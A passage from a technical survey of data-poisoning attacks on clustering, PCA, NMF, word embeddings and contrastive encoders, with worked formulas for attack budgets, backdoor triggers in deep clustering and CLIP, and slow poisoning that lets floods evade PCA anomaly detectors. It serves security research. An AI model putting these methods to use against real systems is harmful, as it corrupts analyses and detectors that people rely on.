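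Suppose the apps at the two ends have $n$ features each and none in common. Each mine gives up a fraction $x$ of the first app's features and takes the same number from the second. Neighbouring apps then share $(1-x)n$ features out of $(1+x)n$, so the attacker needs

$$\frac{1-x}{1+x} = T, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x = \frac{1-T}{1+T}.$$

Replacing all the features takes $1/x$ steps, and a chain has one fewer mine than it has steps. The number of mines is therefore

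$$\frac{1+T}{1-T} - 1,$$

which is the count that Crussell and Kegelmeyer give. It comes to 2 for $T = 0.5$ and 18 for $T = 0.9$. With 30 features per app and a threshold of 0.5, the first mine has 20 features from the first app and 10 from the second, and the second mine has 10 and 20. Every neighbouring pair in the chain shares 20 features out of 40. Apps that already have features in common need fewer mines, so the formula gives an upper bound for apps of equal size.

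If two apps differ greatly in size, the attacker must first enlarge the smaller one by adding features from the larger one, as Crussell and Kegelmeyer explain in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit, Supplementary Material*. Each mine can be $1/T$ times the size of the one before, so the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the size ratio. At $T = 0.9$, a tenfold increase takes about 22 mines. By then most of the features come from the larger app, so little difference remains.

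### A higher minimum count makes bridges more expensive

DBSCAN's other setting, MinPts, can stop a thin bridge from merging two clusters. *A density-sensitive hierarchical clustering method* (2012) observes that DBSCAN doesn't merge clusters if the points between them have too few neighbours to be core points. The points at the ends of the bridge join the cluster next to them, and those in the middle may count as noise.

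A single chain is enough when MinPts is 2 or 3, because each mine has itself and one neighbour on either side within range. For a MinPts of 5, it needs two neighbours on each side, so the attacker has to place the mines closer together. The supplement handles larger odd values by replacing $T$ in the formula with

$$T' = T^{1/m}, \qquad m = \frac{\text{MinPts}-1}{2}.$$

With a MinPts of 5, the number of mines, rounded up, rises from 2 to 5 at $T = 0.5$ and from 18 to 37 at $T = 0.9$. Taking a root assumes that similarity multiplies from one step to the next, which isn't quite true of Jaccard similarity. Counting the replaced features directly gives $m(1+T)/(1-T) - 1$, which produces the same whole numbers in these cases. The apps at the ends must also be core points, which can take up to $2 \times \text{MinPts}$ more mines.

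HDBSCAN has a similar setting, and according to *Sonic* the algorithm behaves much like single linkage when the minimum is 1. Thin bridges should therefore also work against HDBSCAN when the minimum is low. A higher minimum would require a denser bridge, but the DBSCAN formula can't give the exact number of points because HDBSCAN adapts its radius to different parts of the data.

### What the mergers did to plagiarism detection

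Crussell and Kegelmeyer tested the attack on 273 randomly selected AnDarwin clusters containing 1,394 apps and measured how accurately the tool still identified plagiarism. They report that even a small number of mergers greatly reduced this accuracy. They tried up to roughly 1,200 mines, nearly one for every real app, but accuracy began to fall well before that.

If one developer has published five versions of a flashlight app and another has published four versions of a calculator, the two clusters raise no suspicion. Once a bridge joins them, all nine apps look like possible plagiarism. At $T = 0.5$, two published apps could be enough to cause this false alarm. Crussell and Kegelmeyer call this a "confidence attack" because the defender may waste time on false alarms or stop trusting the system.

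The attacker must also choose which clusters to merge. Crussell and Kegelmeyer compared several orders, including random selection, nearest clusters first, largest first and those with the most authors first. The measured damage depended on both the order and the score used. The adjusted Rand index, which compares groupings pair by pair, changed much more than two scores based on information theory, homogeneity and adjusted mutual information. An analyst who monitored only one of those two could underestimate the attack.

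The researchers planned all the bridges from the original clustering, without updating it after each merger. An added point could have landed near a third cluster and joined that as well. They checked each bridge and found that it merged exactly two clusters, probably because Android apps have so many possible features that unrelated apps rarely lie close together. In a more crowded dataset, accidental mergers could save the attacker some work.

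A defender can make bridges need more added points by raising $T$ or MinPts, but Crussell and Kegelmeyer warn that AnDarwin would then miss some copied apps. A copy that replaces a fifth of the original's features has a similarity of 0.67 to it, so the two apps are neighbours at $T = 0.5$. At $T = 0.9$, where an attacker needs up to 18 mines per merger, a copy is a neighbour of the original only if it replaces at most about one feature in 19.

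## Do k-means and deep clustering resist poisoning better?

K-means doesn't join points through chains, so a thin bridge has little effect on it. The seven added points (3 through 9) merged the two groups under single linkage, but k-means with two clusters divides the 13 points near the middle and keeps 0, 1 and 2 apart from 10, 11 and 12. An attacker can instead exploit the fact that k-means minimises a sum of squared distances, which lets a single distant point outweigh many near ones.

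### How far away must an outlier be?

The k-means objective is the sum of the squared distances between the points and the centres of their clusters. For the six original points, this sum is 4 with the two natural clusters and 154 with a single cluster.

Suppose an attacker adds one point at 25. If it joins 10, 11 and 12, that cluster's centre moves to 14.5 and the total squared distance from points to their centres is 151. If it has a cluster to itself, the other six points must share one and the total is 154, so the natural clusters are still the better solution. If the attacker adds the point at 26 instead, keeping the natural clusters gives a total of 172.75, while isolating the new point still gives 154, so the best solution now merges all six original points.

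The program won't always find that solution. With starting centres at 1 and 11, k-means keeps the natural clusters, because the centres settle at 1 and 14.75 and the boundary between them stays below 10. From that start, the attacker would have to place the point beyond 43 to merge them. But if 26 is one of the starting centres, all six points merge. K-means++, a common way of choosing the starting centres, picks the first at random and favours points far from it for the second. It selects 26 as one of the two about 61% of the time. Running the program several times and keeping the result with the smallest total squared distance from points to their centres is normally careful practice, but here it helps the attacker because it will almost certainly produce the merger.

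The required distance grows with the size of the clusters. Take two clusters of $a$ points each, with centres a distance $D$ apart, and put $m$ added points together on the far side of one cluster, at a distance $t$ from its centre. Merging the clusters adds $aD^2/2$ to the cost, and keeping the added points in the nearer cluster adds $\frac{am}{a+m}t^2$. The merger is therefore cheaper when

$$t > D\sqrt{\frac{a+m}{2m}}.$$

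To make k-means merge two clusters of 1,000 points each, a single added point must be more than 22 times as far from the nearer centre as the centres are from each other. Ten added points must be about seven times as far. Under single linkage, two added points can merge clusters of any size if the gap between the clusters is narrow enough.

Points this extreme are easy to find and remove. A check on the range of values would catch them, and they also show up in the clustering, because one of the two clusters contains only these points.

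### Moving one ordinary-looking point

In *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019) describe an attack that avoids obvious outliers. The attacker moves one existing point near the boundary between two clusters so that other, unaltered points change cluster. Chhabra et al. call these unaltered points "spill-over" samples.

For example, k-means with two clusters splits the points 0, 2, 4, 10, 12, 19, 21 and 23 between 12 and 19, with a total squared error of 115.2. Suppose the attacker moves the point at 10 to 21, the middle of the second cluster. The mean of the first cluster falls from 5.6 to 4.5, farther from 12. The total squared error is now 91 if 12 stays in the first cluster and 80.8 if it joins the second, so in the best solution 12 switches clusters too. No outlier test would find the altered point at 21.

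Chhabra and colleagues use the same move to prove that spill-over can happen in k-means. Removing a point $x$ from a cluster with $n_1$ members and centre $c_1$ shifts the centre away from $x$ by $(c_1 - x)/(n_1 - 1)$. In a large cluster this shift is tiny, so another point changes clusters only if it was already very close to the boundary. The proof shows that such a point can exist, but not that every dataset has one.

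Their method picks the point in one cluster nearest to the centre of the other. It then tries many small alterations of that point and keeps the one that changes the co-membership matrix most. The attacker must have the data, be able to see how altered versions cluster, and know roughly how the program measures distance, but doesn't need to know the algorithm. The method requires exactly two clusters that a straight boundary can separate.

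To keep the point inconspicuous, they limit how unusual it may become on a measure called Mahalanobis depth,

$$\mathcal{D}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + (x-\bar{x})^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\bar{x})},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the centre of a cluster and $\Sigma$ describes its spread. The depth is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 far away. They add up a point's depths in the two clusters. For data with many features they calculate this for each feature separately and use the lowest value. The altered point has to score above the lowest tenth of the dataset.

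The attack had little effect on k-means, changing the cluster of about 1% of the points in each dataset. Two of 140 wheat kernels changed cluster, as did five of 400 recordings of hand postures, and both counts include the altered point itself.

The attack did more damage to Ward's method, a form of hierarchical clustering that repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the sum of squares. Altering one image moved 24 of 181 handwritten 4s into the cluster of 1s, and 21 of 164 handwritten 9s into the cluster of 8s. On images from MNIST, a larger collection of digits, it moved 11 of 192 in one test and 2 of 176 in another. The datasets differ, so these results don't compare the algorithms fairly. A plausible reason for the gap is that Ward's method never undoes a merger, so one changed merger can move a whole branch of points into the other cluster, whereas k-means can reassign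 each point separately.

The outlier test also missed invalid pixel values in some of the altered images. *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, by Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo, points out that these values were above the maximum the image format allows. When they cut the values back to the maximum, the number of 4s that switched fell from 24 to 21 in the first dataset and from 11 to 9 in MNIST. The attack still worked, but a defender could have rejected the uncorrected images by checking for invalid pixel values.

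### Attacks that only query the algorithm

Cinà and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by combining and randomly changing earlier ones. Each candidate is a table $\epsilon$ of changes to the dataset $X$. The attacker submits $X + \epsilon$ to the clustering program $\mathcal{C}$, looks at the clusters that come back, and scores the candidate by

$$\mathrm{AMI}\big(\mathcal{C}(X),\, \mathcal{C}(X+\epsilon)\big) + \lambda \lVert\epsilon\rVert_0 \lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty.$$

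Adjusted mutual information (AMI) is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones, so the attacker wants a low value. The second term, weighted by the constant $\lambda$, penalizes conspicuous attacks by multiplying the number of altered values by the largest alteration.

The search starts with one random candidate. In each round it picks an earlier candidate, with better ones more likely, and swaps some of its values with those of the latest candidate. It then adds random noise to some values and resets others to zero. A shortcut restricts the noise to directions that lead towards the centre of a chosen target cluster. The researchers prove that the search eventually reaches the best possible attack, but the main experiments used only 110 queries per attack, far too few for that guarantee to mean much in practice.

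With a single altered image, as in the spill-over experiments, the new search often did better than the earlier attack. On MNIST it moved 12 images from the cluster of 3s to the cluster of 2s, compared with 2 for the earlier attack, even though it could change each pixel by only half as much. Against k-means, however, it moved the same number of points as the earlier attack, two wheat kernels and five hand postures. It did so with much smaller alterations, changing on average about one feature of a hand posture instead of nine. Since a second search method moved no more points, the numbers may be small because one ordinary-looking point can do little to k-means.

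An attacker who can alter many points does much more damage. Cinà and colleagues clustered 800 pictures of ankle boots and 800 of shirts, and altered between 1% and 60% of the boots. The upper end is 480 pictures, or 30% of the dataset, which is a very large attack. They tested k-means++, Ward's method and spectral clustering, which groups points by analysing a network of their similarities. The paper plots the losses but doesn't tabulate them. The AMI of all three algorithms fell as the alterations grew, and k-means++ held up better than spectral clustering. The gap between them widened on colour photographs that a pretrained neural network had turned into embeddings. The embeddings improved the clusters on clean data but didn't protect them from poisoning.

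Running k-means repeatedly didn't stop the attack either. For newsgroup posts about baseball and guns, the program ran k-means 20 times from random starts and kept the result with the best silhouette score, a measure of how well points fit their clusters. The attack still substantially lowered the AMI. Attacks that optimised the adjusted Rand index or the distance between co-membership matrices gave similar results to those that optimised AMI.

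The attacker may not need the victim's data. In another test, the researchers computed the altered pictures from one random sample of boots and shirts and evaluated them on a second, and the attack still made the clustering worse. The alterations that misled k-means also misled several classifiers trained on clean pictures, though this is evasion, not poisoning, because the classifiers had already been trained.

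Each query reruns the clustering on the whole dataset, which is slow for large collections. *Sonic* speeds up the same kind of search with FISHDBC, an approximate version of HDBSCAN that can update its clusters when new points arrive. The attacker clusters the untouched data once and then adds each new version of the altered points. With 1% of the points altered, this was 27 times faster than querying HDBSCAN directly on MNIST and 84 times faster on colour photographs. With 10% altered, it was 8 to 10 times faster on MNIST and 22 times faster on the photographs. However, the attacker must know enough about the target algorithm to choose a suitable substitute, so the attack no longer relies on queries alone.

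*Sonic* also measured transfer, meaning how well an attack computed against one algorithm works on another. The table shows the AMI after attacks computed with the HDBSCAN substitute. The small attack altered 1% of the MNIST images or 5% of the newsgroup posts. The large attack altered 10% of either dataset and allowed bigger changes to each value.

| Algorithm attacked | MNIST, small | MNIST, large | Newsgroups, small | Newsgroups, large |
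|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| DBSCAN | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Single linkage | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Complete linkage | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Average linkage | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Ward's method | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The scores for DBSCAN and single linkage hardly depend on the size of the attack, which suggests that the small attack already does nearly all the damage possible. Ward's method did best on the newsgroup posts and was unharmed by the small attack on MNIST. *Sonic* didn't test k-means, but Ward's method is designed to limit the same sum of squares, so it's the nearest available evidence. The table may still overstate how well Ward's method resists poisoning. When the researchers attacked it directly with the large budget instead of transferring an attack from HDBSCAN, its AMI on the newsgroup posts fell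 to about 0.58.

### Attacks on the fairness of clusters

An attacker can also make clustering less fair to some groups of people. Fair clustering algorithms try to give each cluster about the same mix of protected groups as the whole dataset, for example a similar mix of ages. According to *Fairness Degrading Adversarial Attacks Against Clustering Algorithms* (2021), the first such attack targeted k-median, which is similar to k-means but minimises distances without squaring them. The attack assumed full knowledge of the system and poisoned the data points themselves.

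*Robust Fair Clustering* (Chhabra, Li and colleagues, 2022) attacks clustering algorithms designed to be fair. These algorithms need a label for each person's group, though they aren't given the correct clusters. The attacker changes only these group labels, for a small share of the records. The algorithm balances the groups as labelled, and the real mix among the unaltered records becomes more uneven. The attacker knows part of the data and can query the algorithm, but doesn't know how it works. The attack uses a search method suited to discrete choices.

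They measure fairness with a score called balance, which is the lowest ratio of any group's share of a cluster to its share of the dataset. A balance of 1 means every cluster has the same mix as the dataset, and 0 means at least one cluster lacks a group. In a demonstration with 20 points, the attacker controlled the labels of six. The other 14 were split equally between two groups. Before the attack, each cluster had equal numbers of these 14 points from both groups. Afterwards, one cluster had four of the 14, only one of them from the first group. That group's share was a quarter instead of a half, so the balance fell from 1 to 0.5.

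The results on larger datasets were mixed. The researchers switched 15% of the group labels and compared their attack with random switching. The attack most clearly outdid random switching against a k-median algorithm called SFD on photographs of office objects, where the group was the type of camera. SFD's balance fell from 0.48 to 0.06 under the attack and to 0.21 under random switching. On handwritten digits from two sources, its balance fell from 0.29 to zero under both. Another algorithm, KFC, fell from 0.73 to 0.35 on the digits under the attack and to 0.61 under random switching, though its scores varied widely between the ten random seeds. A third algorithm's balance was already close to zero on both datasets before the attack.

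The quality of the clusters usually changed little. For SFD on the office photographs, normalised mutual information with the true categories fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. In other cases it rose slightly, so an analyst who monitored only cluster quality could miss the attack. However, digits and office objects are a weak substitute for the loan applicants and job candidates who motivate this research.

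### Deep clustering and altered inputs

Unlike plain clustering, deep clustering produces a trained model that can assign new images to clusters, so it is vulnerable to evasion as well as poisoning.

The earlier comparison with SPSA comes from *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models* (2022), by Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra, which studies only evasion. Their own attack trains a second network to generate small amounts of noise for the images. Neither attack changes the training data, so the results don't show how many poisoned training images a deep clustering model would tolerate.

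Chhabra and colleagues show how easily small changes can move images between learned clusters. The noise they added worsened the results of every model they tested, and usually did most harm to those that clustered clean images less well. In their examples from a set of small colour photographs, contrastive clustering (CC), one of the weaker models, put altered images of aeroplanes, frogs, horses and ships all in the cat cluster.

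Poisoning research on deep clustering is more recent. *Sonic* cites a 2024 attack by Zhang and Tang on two models, deep k-means and VaDE. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* provides the most detailed evidence, reporting an attack on CC and three related models.

### A patch that the network mistakes for content

A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. Here the trigger is a coloured patch, which the attacker pastes onto some of the training images without changing anything else.

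Contrastive clustering learns without labels by making two altered copies of every training image, for example by cropping it, flipping it or changing its colours. These alterations are called augmentations. The network turns the copies into two lists of numbers, $z_i$ and $z'_i$, and trains to make them similar to each other and different from those of the other images in the batch. For one of the copies, the quantity it minimises is

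$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z'_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z'_j)/\tau\big) + \sum_{j \neq i}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau\big)},$$

where $j$ runs over the batch, $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity, and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences count. The idea is that whatever survives cropping and recolouring, such as the shape of a dog, is probably what the picture shows.

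A patch that survives the augmentations meets the same test, because it appears in both copies and distinguishes the image from nearly all the others. It is also easier to recognise than an object such as a dog. The experiments used batches of 256 images, so with 10% of the images poisoned and ten different patches, only two or three images in a typical batch share a patch. The network can therefore match the two copies of a poisoned image by the patch, and it learns to represent the patch as if it were content.

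A second part of the training makes the two copies agree on a cluster. Images with the same patch already have similar representations, so this step tends to tie the patch to particular clusters. After training, adding the patch to a new image can move that image towards those clusters, whatever it shows.

### How much damage did the backdoor do?

The researchers poisoned 5% to 20% of the images in ImageNet-10 (ten kinds of object), ImageNet-Dogs (15 breeds) and STL-10 (ten kinds of animal and vehicle). They gave each class its own patch during training and then tested images with a different class's patch. The table shows CC's clustering accuracy, the percentage of images in the right cluster once each cluster has been paired with a class. The first number is for clean images and the second for images with a patch.

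| Training images poisoned | ImageNet-10: clean / patch | ImageNet-Dogs: clean / patch | STL-10: clean / patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 / 89.0 | 36.6 / 36.5 | 74.8 / 74.5 |
| 5% | 88.9 / 86.8 | 40.5 / 16.7 | 78.7 / 9.3 |
| 10% | 88.4 / 73.3 | 25.1 / 10.1 | 76.5 / 10.4 |
| 15% | 88.8 / 61.8 | 37.2 / 9.6 | 75.1 / 9.6 |
| 20% | 90.2 / 58.4 | 35.1 / 7.2 | 74.5 / 8.4 |

The patch barely affects a model trained on clean data (first row), so the later losses come from what the network learned during poisoned training. Accuracy on clean images mostly stayed close to normal, except on ImageNet-Dogs at 10%, where it fell to 25.1 before recovering at higher rates. That pattern looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of the poison, but one score per setting isn't enough to tell.

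The vulnerability depends heavily on the dataset. Poisoning 5% of STL-10, or 650 images, destroyed clustering accuracy on patched images, but the same share barely affected ImageNet-10. These budgets are large compared with the attack on single linkage, in which two images, 0.2% of the data, broke up a clustering of handwritten digits. The effect of poisoning less than 5% remains an open question.

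The other three models were also vulnerable. With 10% of ImageNet-10 poisoned, accuracy on patched images fell from about 90% to 28.8% for VTCC, 65.6% for SACC and 70.9% for PCLC. The size of the trigger also mattered. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels reduced CC's accuracy to 73.3%, compared with 82.9% for a smaller patch and 79.4% for a larger one. Cropping and recolouring may weaken a small patch, while a large one may hide too much of the picture.

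Four other kinds of trigger, including blended images, slight warping and changes to an image's frequencies, lowered accuracy by only about 3 to 6 points. The strongest attack used a visible patch, so "hidden" in the paper's title refers to the model's normal behaviour on clean images.

### Could the attacker choose the cluster?

The paper lists moving images into a target cluster as one of the attacker's possible goals, but its experiments don't measure how many patched images reached a cluster the attacker had chosen. They report accuracy, normalised mutual information and the adjusted Rand index.

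The accuracy scores can't fill this gap. With ten classes and ten clusters, even random clusters score at least 10% under the best pairing of clusters with classes. Several scores for STL-10 are lower, so the researchers presumably kept the pairing they had found on clean images. With that pairing, patched dogs would score near zero if they all landed in the ship cluster, and about 10% if they scattered at random.

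Normalised mutual information helps a little, because it doesn't depend on which cluster belongs to which class. At 10% poisoning on STL-10, it was 43.6 out of 100 for patched images and 68.5 for clean ones. Patched images of the same class therefore still tended to stay together after leaving their usual clusters, which would fit a partly directed move. On ImageNet-Dogs it fell from 40.6 to 6.4, so the patched images kept almost none of their original grouping. They may have scattered, or most of them may have collapsed into a few clusters.

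In a further experiment, the researchers put a patch on only one class of ImageNet-10 during training and then on images from the other classes during testing. Accuracy fell from 89.3 to 80.5. This setup was well suited to counting how many images moved to the poisoned class's cluster, but the researchers reported only the overall scores. They demonstrated a disruption attack that the attacker can switch on with a patch, but whether the same method can send images to a chosen cluster is still untested.

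## Can poisoning steer learned factors, directions and embeddings?

The patch attack on deep clustering did not show whether an attacker could choose where the images go. With PCA, an attacker can calculate beforehand how added points will change the leading direction, because that direction depends only on sums of squares and products of the data, and each added point changes those sums by a known amount.

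### Turning the leading direction of PCA

Suppose 100 points are centred on zero, with a variance of 4 along one axis, a variance of 1 along the other and no correlation between them. The squared coordinates add up to 400 on the first axis and 100 on the second, so the first axis is the leading direction. An attacker then adds four points on the second axis, two at +10 and two at −10, which make up less than 4% of the resulting data. These points keep the average at zero but raise the second axis's total to 500, so the leading direction turns by 90 degrees.

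In general, suppose there are $n$ clean points with variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ along the two axes. If the attacker adds $m$ points at a distance $t$ from the centre, half on each side of the weaker axis, that axis takes the lead when

$$m t^2 > n(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2).$$

The right side is 300 in the example. Points at a distance of 10 are easy to spot because they lie ten standard deviations out on their axis. If the attacker stays within three standard deviations, each point contributes only 9, and the attack takes 34 points, a quarter of the resulting data. The formula also shows that directions with similar variances are easy to swap. In a real table, the first direction often has much more variance than the rest, while the fourth and fifth are nearly tied, so an analyst who interprets the later directions relies on the ones that are easier to change.

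A structure-targeted attack can also aim at directions between the axes, such as the diagonal at 45 degrees to the first axis. Four points on the diagonal, at a distance of 10, turn the leading direction by only about 27 degrees, because the clean data still pull it towards the first axis. The attacker therefore has to overshoot, and a few lines of arithmetic give the angle needed. If the four points lie at about 69 degrees, still at a distance of 10 and with two on each side of the centre, both axes have a total of 450 and the leading direction is exactly the diagonal.

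An attacker who can edit the existing data doesn't need outliers. Let $a$ and $b$ be the square roots of the two totals after the attack. They start at 20 and 10, and the sum of squared changes to the data must be at least $(20-a)^2 + (10-b)^2$. The totals are equal when $a = b$, and the smallest change that achieves this gives $a = b = 15$. To get there, the attacker shrinks every first coordinate by a quarter and stretches every second coordinate by half. The squared changes add up to 50, so a typical point, which lies about 2.2 from the centre, moves by about 0.7. Any further stretching gives the second axis the larger total. No single point looks odd, but the attacker needs write access to the whole table.

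### Preparing a network for a later attack

The best-known target of PCA poisoning is a detector for unusual network traffic. The operator of a large network records how much traffic each link carries in each time interval and runs PCA on the resulting table. The leading directions describe normal traffic. The detector splits each new measurement into a part along those directions and a remainder, and raises an alarm when the remainder is large.

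*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies an attacker who plans to flood part of such a network without being noticed. While the detector is collecting training data, the attacker sends extra traffic along the route of the planned flood. This raises the variance along that route, which turns PCA's leading directions towards it. Most of the later flood then lies along directions that the detector treats as normal, and the remainder is small. The attacker chooses the direction in advance, as in the example of the diagonal, and uses poisoning to make later evasion possible.

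Rubinstein and colleagues tested three ways of adding the traffic. Moderate amounts made the detector perform almost as badly as one that raises alarms at random. In earlier work, the same researchers found that keeping more principal components did not protect the detector.

A sudden rise in traffic during training could set off an alarm, so *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* considers a slower attack, spread over successive retrainings. A detector that retrains on recent data will accept slightly unusual traffic, treat it as normal after the next retraining, and then accept slightly more unusual traffic.

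In the 100-point example, suppose a detector retrains every week on that week's data and keeps one leading direction. It discards any point more than three standard deviations from zero on the other axis, using the previous week's standard deviation. The attacker supplies 10% of each week's points and places them right at the limit, half on each side of zero.

| Week | Limit on the second axis | Variance on the second axis | Variance on the first axis |
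|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

In the fourth week the second axis becomes the leading axis, and from then on the detector treats movement along it as normal. A single week of poisoning within the original limit would not have come close to causing this change.

A slow attack still fails if the attacker controls too little of the data. If the attacker supplies 5% of the points, the variance on the second axis levels off at about 1.7 and the attack never succeeds, however many weeks it lasts. In this example, the attacker needs to control more than a twelfth of the data. Real detectors use more directions and a different alarm rule, so their thresholds will differ, but the success of a slow attack on any such system depends on whether each round of poison widens the limit by more than the clean data narrow it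 again.

Slow poisoning works less well on some other detectors. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied autoencoders used to detect attacks on industrial control systems. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses data and then tries to rebuild it, and a large rebuilding error counts as a sign of an attack. Kravchik and Shabtai retrained the detectors as new data arrived and concluded that they appear to resist poisoning better than models in other fields do. Industrial sensors record physical processes such as water levels, which may leave an attacker less freedom than network traffic does.

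### Changing the features that NMF finds

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) has a reputation for tolerating noise. If an attacker adds a table of small changes, $\delta$, to the table $X$, the old factors $W$ and $H$ still describe the result nearly as well as before:

$$\lVert X + \delta - WH \rVert \le \lVert X - WH \rVert + \lVert \delta \rVert.$$

After an attacker changes the data table, the best new factors must fit it at least as well as the old ones do, so the reconstruction error can't rise by more than the size of the change. But an analyst who uses non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to find topics or parts of images interprets the factors themselves, and quite different factors can reproduce nearly the same table. *LaFA* (Vu, Nebgen and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that targets the factors instead of the reconstruction error.

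Vu and colleagues first needed to measure how far the factors had moved. Like topics, NMF's features have no fixed order, and doubling a column of $W$ while halving the matching row of $H$ leaves the product unchanged. They therefore scale each column of $W$ and its matching row of $H$ to equal size, then find the one-to-one pairing of new and old features with the smallest total difference. The feature error is the difference remaining after pairing, divided by the size of the old features.

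To increase this error, the attacker needs to know how each feature responds to a change in each entry of the table. One method works backwards through NMF's updates, but it has to store all of them, typically about 10,000. The other relies on the condition that once NMF has converged, one more update leaves the factors unchanged. It applies the implicit function theorem, which also gave the exact gradient for LDA, to that condition. Mei and Zhu avoided inverting the theorem's large matrix by holding LDA's shares fixed, but Vu and colleagues invert theirs, which makes the second method slower. On 471 small face images, it used about 6 gigabytes of memory and took nearly five minutes, while the first method used 8.4 gigabytes and took 76 seconds. On MNIST, the second method took about 87 minutes.

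The clearest results come from an artificial table of 100 rows and 200 columns, built from three features. The first two features combined smooth bumps with narrow spikes. The third mixed the two bumps and added its own spike, so it would be redundant without the spikes. Vu and colleagues first moved the table straight towards a version with no spikes. The feature error stayed low until they had changed the input by about 18%, then jumped to about 40%. Their optimised attack reached the same error with a change of about 3%, moving no entry by more than 0.02. When entries could move by up to 0.04, a spike disappeared and NMF found only two distinct features. The reconstruction error stayed about as large as the added noise throughout, so an analyst who checked only how well the factors fit the table would have noticed little wrong.

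The design of this table suggests that topics in real data are more vulnerable when they share most of their vocabulary. If two topics differ in only a handful of words, an attacker could make them merge by evening out the counts of those words. To target a topic with its own distinct vocabulary, an attacker would have to change much more text.

Vu and colleagues also attacked four real datasets but reported the errors only in plots. On genomic data, the feature error rose steadily with the size of the change. Changes of 0.002 to 0.008 per pixel visibly distorted some of the five features learned from the faces and introduced new ones. Changes of 0.002 affected fine details in the ten features learned from MNIST. Larger changes were needed to affect the 16 features learned from simple drawings of a swimmer, because those features are cleaner and more distinct.

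The pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and an ordinary greyscale image file stores 256 levels, so a change of 0.002 is about half a level. If the attacker had to save the altered images as ordinary files, rounding would erase some of the changes and double others, much as it can undo an attack spread thinly across word counts. The attack also edits the whole table, so it suits an insider or someone who tampers with a stored file better than someone who contributes a few records.

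Vu and colleagues' attacks, which they call targeted, are disruption attacks because the attacker doesn't choose which features NMF will find. The same gradient could be used for a structure-targeted attack, but the experiments don't include one, so they don't show which target features an attacker could reach or how much of the table would have to change.

### Moving a word among its neighbours

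Factorisation is also close to how word embeddings work. GloVe and word2vec, two standard methods, place words close together if they often occur side by side or tend to have the same neighbours. Anyone who can add text to the corpus, for example by editing Wikipedia, can therefore influence where a word is placed.

Schuster and colleagues turned this into an attack in *Humpty Dumpty*. They found a formula that uses counts of which words occur together to estimate how close two words will be after training. The attacker uses the formula to choose which counts to raise, then writes short passages that raise them. The attack can make one word a top-ranked neighbour of another, or move a word from one group of related words to another. Both goals are structure-targeted, and the attacker can plan for either without retraining the embedding.

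A simplified embedding shows what determines the cost. Suppose it compares two words by the cosine of the angle between their lists of neighbour counts, which is 1 for identical proportions and 0 for words with no neighbours in common. The attacker wants to move a word towards an unrelated one, and plants passages that use it among the other word's usual neighbours. If the planted counts are $x$ times as large as the word's original counts, the similarity between the two words becomes

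$$\frac{x}{\sqrt{1+x^2}}.$$

Doubling the number of times the word occurs ($x = 1$) raises the similarity from 0 to 0.71, and tripling it raises the similarity to 0.89. A word with 100 occurrences needs about 100 planted ones to reach 0.71, and a word with 100,000 needs about 100,000, regardless of the size of the rest of the corpus. Rare surnames, new product names and recent slang take few planted occurrences to move, and an attacker can determine the meaning of a brand-new word almost entirely. GloVe and word2vec dampen large counts, so their exact numbers would differ.

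Poisoning an embedding can damage the systems that use it. Schuster and colleagues manipulated a CV search engine that adds related words to each query, changed how readily name-recognition software detected certain names, and made a translation system render new words as a chosen word. They also showed how to write the planted passages so that a language model would rate them as plausible. Many attacks on LDA became weaker when the text had to stay readable, but an embedding is learned from only a few words on either side of each word, so a short natural sentence can contain the necessary pair of words.

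### Encoders that learn from pairs

Contrastive clustering learns by matching two altered copies of an image, while other contrastive encoders, such as CLIP, learn by matching images with their captions. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), Carlini and Terzis attacked encoders like CLIP by adding images with misleading captions to a collection of three million pairs. Three poisoned pairs, or 0.0001% of the data, could make the model misclassify one particular image with a label the attacker chose. A backdoor that worked on any image carrying a small patch required about 300 pairs, or 0.01%.

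These attacks need very few poisoned examples because captions act much like labels. If an attacker pairs a photograph of a dog with several captions about aeroplanes, training moves the photograph's embedding directly towards the embeddings of captions about aeroplanes. The captions also let the attacker name the target in plain words.

An encoder that learns from images alone has no captions for an attacker to alter, so everything the attacker wants it to learn has to be in the pixels. The patch attack on contrastive clustering used at least 5% of the images. That share isn't directly comparable with the budget of the caption attack, because the patch experiments measured general damage and didn't include smaller shares. Still, the lack of captions is a reason to expect attacks on these encoders to need more data and offer less control.

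### Planting a correlation without changing any frequency

*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* describes an attack on image generators, which learn from a collection of pictures and produce similar new ones. The attacker aims to change the association between two features while leaving everything else unchanged.

Suppose a dataset has 100 records and two independent yes/no features, each present in half the records. Twenty-five records have both features, 25 have neither, 25 have only the first and 25 have only the second. An attacker replaces five records that have only the first feature with five that have both, and five that have only the second with five that have neither. Now 30 records have both features and 30 have neither. Each feature still occurs 50 times, but the correlation between them has risen from 0 to 0.2.

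In general, the attack turns the proportions $P_{00}, P_{01}, P_{10}, P_{11}$ into

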